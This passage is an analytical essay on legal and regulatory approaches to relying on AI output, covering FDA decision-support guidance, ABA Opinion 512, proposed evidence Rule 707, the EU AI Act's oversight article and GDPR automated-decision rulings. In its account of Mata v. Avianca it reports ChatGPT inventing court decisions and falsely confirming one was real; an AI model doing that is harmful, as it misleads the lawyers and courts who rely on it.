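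The reviewable route requires less insight into a system's reasoning than one might expect. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe their general method, data and validation results in plain language, even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. But the FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise, and much of what it asks for is a description of the record. It says that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient "will aid" the doctor, not that she must be able to see it. An opaque network that worked from symptoms and laboratory results might therefore qualify, as long as doctors could understand the inputs and the evidence behind it.

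The FDA reads the third condition as excluding software that gives a single directive instead of options, but it will not enforce device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Somebody has to establish that no other antibiotic would be appropriate, and a doctor who could easily do that would need the program less.

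The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because a doctor is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output, and because automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that predicts heart disease over several years may qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January changes, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

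In its guidance, the FDA is more optimistic about doctors who have time. The condition is about what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer doesn't ordinarily have to show that doctors use the information to catch mistakes. The FDA does say that some developers may need to run usability tests. In the trials with planted errors, even doctors trained to evaluate a chatbot critically did much worse when its advice was wrong.

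### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association (ABA) places more weight on having a person who is responsible for the result. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to their use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their rules for lawyers on the ABA's model rules.

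Opinion 512 makes the appropriate amount of review depend on the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not leave work that calls for professional judgement to the tool alone. A lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts, for instance, doesn't have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if she has had good experience with it. However, she must check the accuracy of everything she submits to a court, including the citations.

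The contract example allows deference based on a record, but a spot check that finds no errors is limited evidence. If 60 of 1,000 summaries were faulty, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 4% of the time.

The best-known case of a lawyer failing to check AI output is *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata's injury suit against an airline. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed a filing that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. LoDuca hadn't read the decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and was told that it was.

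In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper. He objected that the lawyers had abandoned their responsibility to check the filing, and had then stood by the invented decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. Schwartz did try to verify a citation, but the check achieved little because he asked the AI tool that had produced it.

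Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material listed more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025. That count doesn't show how often AI misleads lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The database probably also over-represents invented cases, which are easier to catch than misused real ones.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes lawyers in American federal courts answerable for what they file. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that a federal committee planned to consider in October 2026 whether lawyers should also have to certify something specific about AI. The committee's agenda materials advised against this, on the grounds that courts already have the tools they need.

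That seems right for invented cases, since a lawyer who reads what she cites will find them. It is less clear what a reasonable inquiry would be if a system became better than lawyers at legal analysis. *Trust Me*, an essay by a teacher of legal ethics, argues that lawyers should double-check AI for now but may later be wise to trust it. It warns that lawyers who let AI do the thinking may be tempted to disown the advice, and asks them to keep feeling responsible for what they help clients do. A client might value this, but a lawyer who feels entirely responsible for an analysis can still be unable to find a mistake in it.

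### Machine output as evidence

Courts have to decide whether a jury should hear an AI system's conclusions. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits expert testimony only if it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system must satisfy these tests. But a party might instead call a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. In an abstract included in Solum's post *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

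The proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and that evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. It thus made roughly the distinction that philosophers dispute, between instruments that people may simply read and systems whose conclusions resemble an expert's.

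The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many commenters objected to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice worried about location data and surveillance footage. The article also reports fears that the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants.

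Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) objected to the premise of the rule. It argued that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion, so the rule rested on a false comparison. The instrument view objects to calling AI an authority on similar grounds. But even if a system has no opinions, a court still needs to know how often its conclusions are right, and the rule would have required a party to show this. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that the text would let in more unreliable evidence. The worry is understandable, since the rule would describe a way to put a machine's conclusion before a jury with no expert to cross-examine.

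Commenters also disagreed about whether a problem existed. One witness searched for cases in which someone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association responded to such doubts by saying that parties were already presenting AI output this way, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI, and other AI output, such as a facial recognition match, raises the same difficulty.

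The committee revised the rule in May 2026. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

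Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. So a record of performance can replace reviewable reasons, as long as a competent person can explain the record and answer questions about it. Under the note, judges would also ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. These questions are a sensible way to decide which past cases count.

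They also demand a lot of judges. MacKenzie argues that a judge who can't assess a tool's reliability or limits isn't exercising informed judgement, even if the developer discloses everything a defendant needs. An expert for each side could help, but a poor defendant may not be able to afford one. If the output reached jurors without an expert, they couldn't watch anyone being cross-examined about it. The note suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

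None of this is in force. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Bellin's abstract, the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the original text, but the committee was still studying the revised one. Baker Botts reports that speakers at panels in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

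### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on human judgement. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

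These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety laws.

Article 14 comes closer than most rules to accounting for the possibility that people may not catch errors, but a person can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. A radiologist may know that she tends to follow a system's ratings without knowing which of today's ratings is wrong. The authority to overrule the system would help her only once she had found the error. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone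 acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But both may make the same mistake, because they will be looking at a face that the system has already marked as a match.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then people can normally ask for human intervention and contest the result.

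In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by having one firm compute the score and another formally make the decision. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the lender decided. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance.

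Under this ruling, an output's legal status depends on what people do with it, so a bank employee's signature isn't enough to make a score merely advisory. This comes close to making deference the legal test. But frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that a bank defers to it. A careful loan officer who examined each applicant's income and debts might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because the score was accurate. A court could learn more from applicants whose records gave good reason to doubt their scores. If the bank refused them too, and nobody could explain why those reasons weren't enough, the bank was probably relying on the score.

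The same court ruled in February 2025 on what people may find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

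Even an opaque system may be able to meet this demand for reviewable reasons. If a customer learns that she would have been accepted with two more years at the same address, she can check whether her address history is correct and argue that it shouldn't matter so much. The company can find out what would have changed the decision by changing the input and running the system again. The explanation would still leave a lot out, since several changes might each have reversed the decision and the company would choose which to mention. It also wouldn't show whether the system predicts unpaid bills accurately, or how many reliable customers the company is willing to turn away to avoid one who doesn't pay.

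### When malpractice law favours the machine

Most of these rules try to keep people from relying too much on machines, but malpractice law could push doctors the other way. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at some diagnosis, American courts will eventually treat its use as part of the standard of care, the level of care a patient is legally entitled to expect. A hospital that relied on its doctors instead could then be liable for mistakes the system would probably have avoided.

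On this argument, the law would require a record, and it would matter little whether anyone could follow the system's reasoning. The prediction is plausible but may take longer to come true than a system's accuracy alone would suggest. American courts have traditionally judged doctors largely by what other competent doctors do, so doctors would not automatically have a duty to use a better machine while few hospitals used it. Calling a system "demonstrably better" also assumes that people agree on how to score it.

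Froomkin and colleagues think a doctor would also take a great legal risk by overriding such a system. Suppose she overrides it in ten yes-or-no cases and is right in six. Her patients do better as a group, because the system was right in only four. But those four patients can show that she rejected a correct diagnosis from a machine with a better record than hers, while the six she helped have no reason to sue. If she had followed the system, six patients would have received the wrong diagnosis, but she could have defended herself by pointing to its record. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore discourage doctors from using the power to disregard an output under Article 14, even when doing so would help patients on average.

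Froomkin and colleagues also worry about every doctor following the machine. If a system consistently misdiagnosed patients with certain symptoms, and doctors always treated them on that basis, the records would contain few cases of any other treatment. The system and outside observers might both fail to detect that another treatment would have worked better. Demand for human diagnosticians would also fall, leaving fewer people able to audit the system or label new training data.

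Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies, including a control group, separate "red" and "blue" teams, and a tax on machine learning to support a corps of expert radiologists. They ultimately proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis. They admit that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors. It could also make some diagnoses worse, since people in experiments have lowered the performance of a better AI system. They also accept that society's interest in keeping human judgement may conflict with a patient's interest in the best result today.

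A hospital could serve both interests better by having doctors diagnose some cases independently, which would maintain their skills and let the hospital audit the system against their answers. The hospital would not always have to let them overrule the system. It is uncertain whether this arrangement would count as meaningful participation. If a court looked only for a doctor's signature beside the machine's diagnosis, the hospital could comply even if no doctor had thought about the case.
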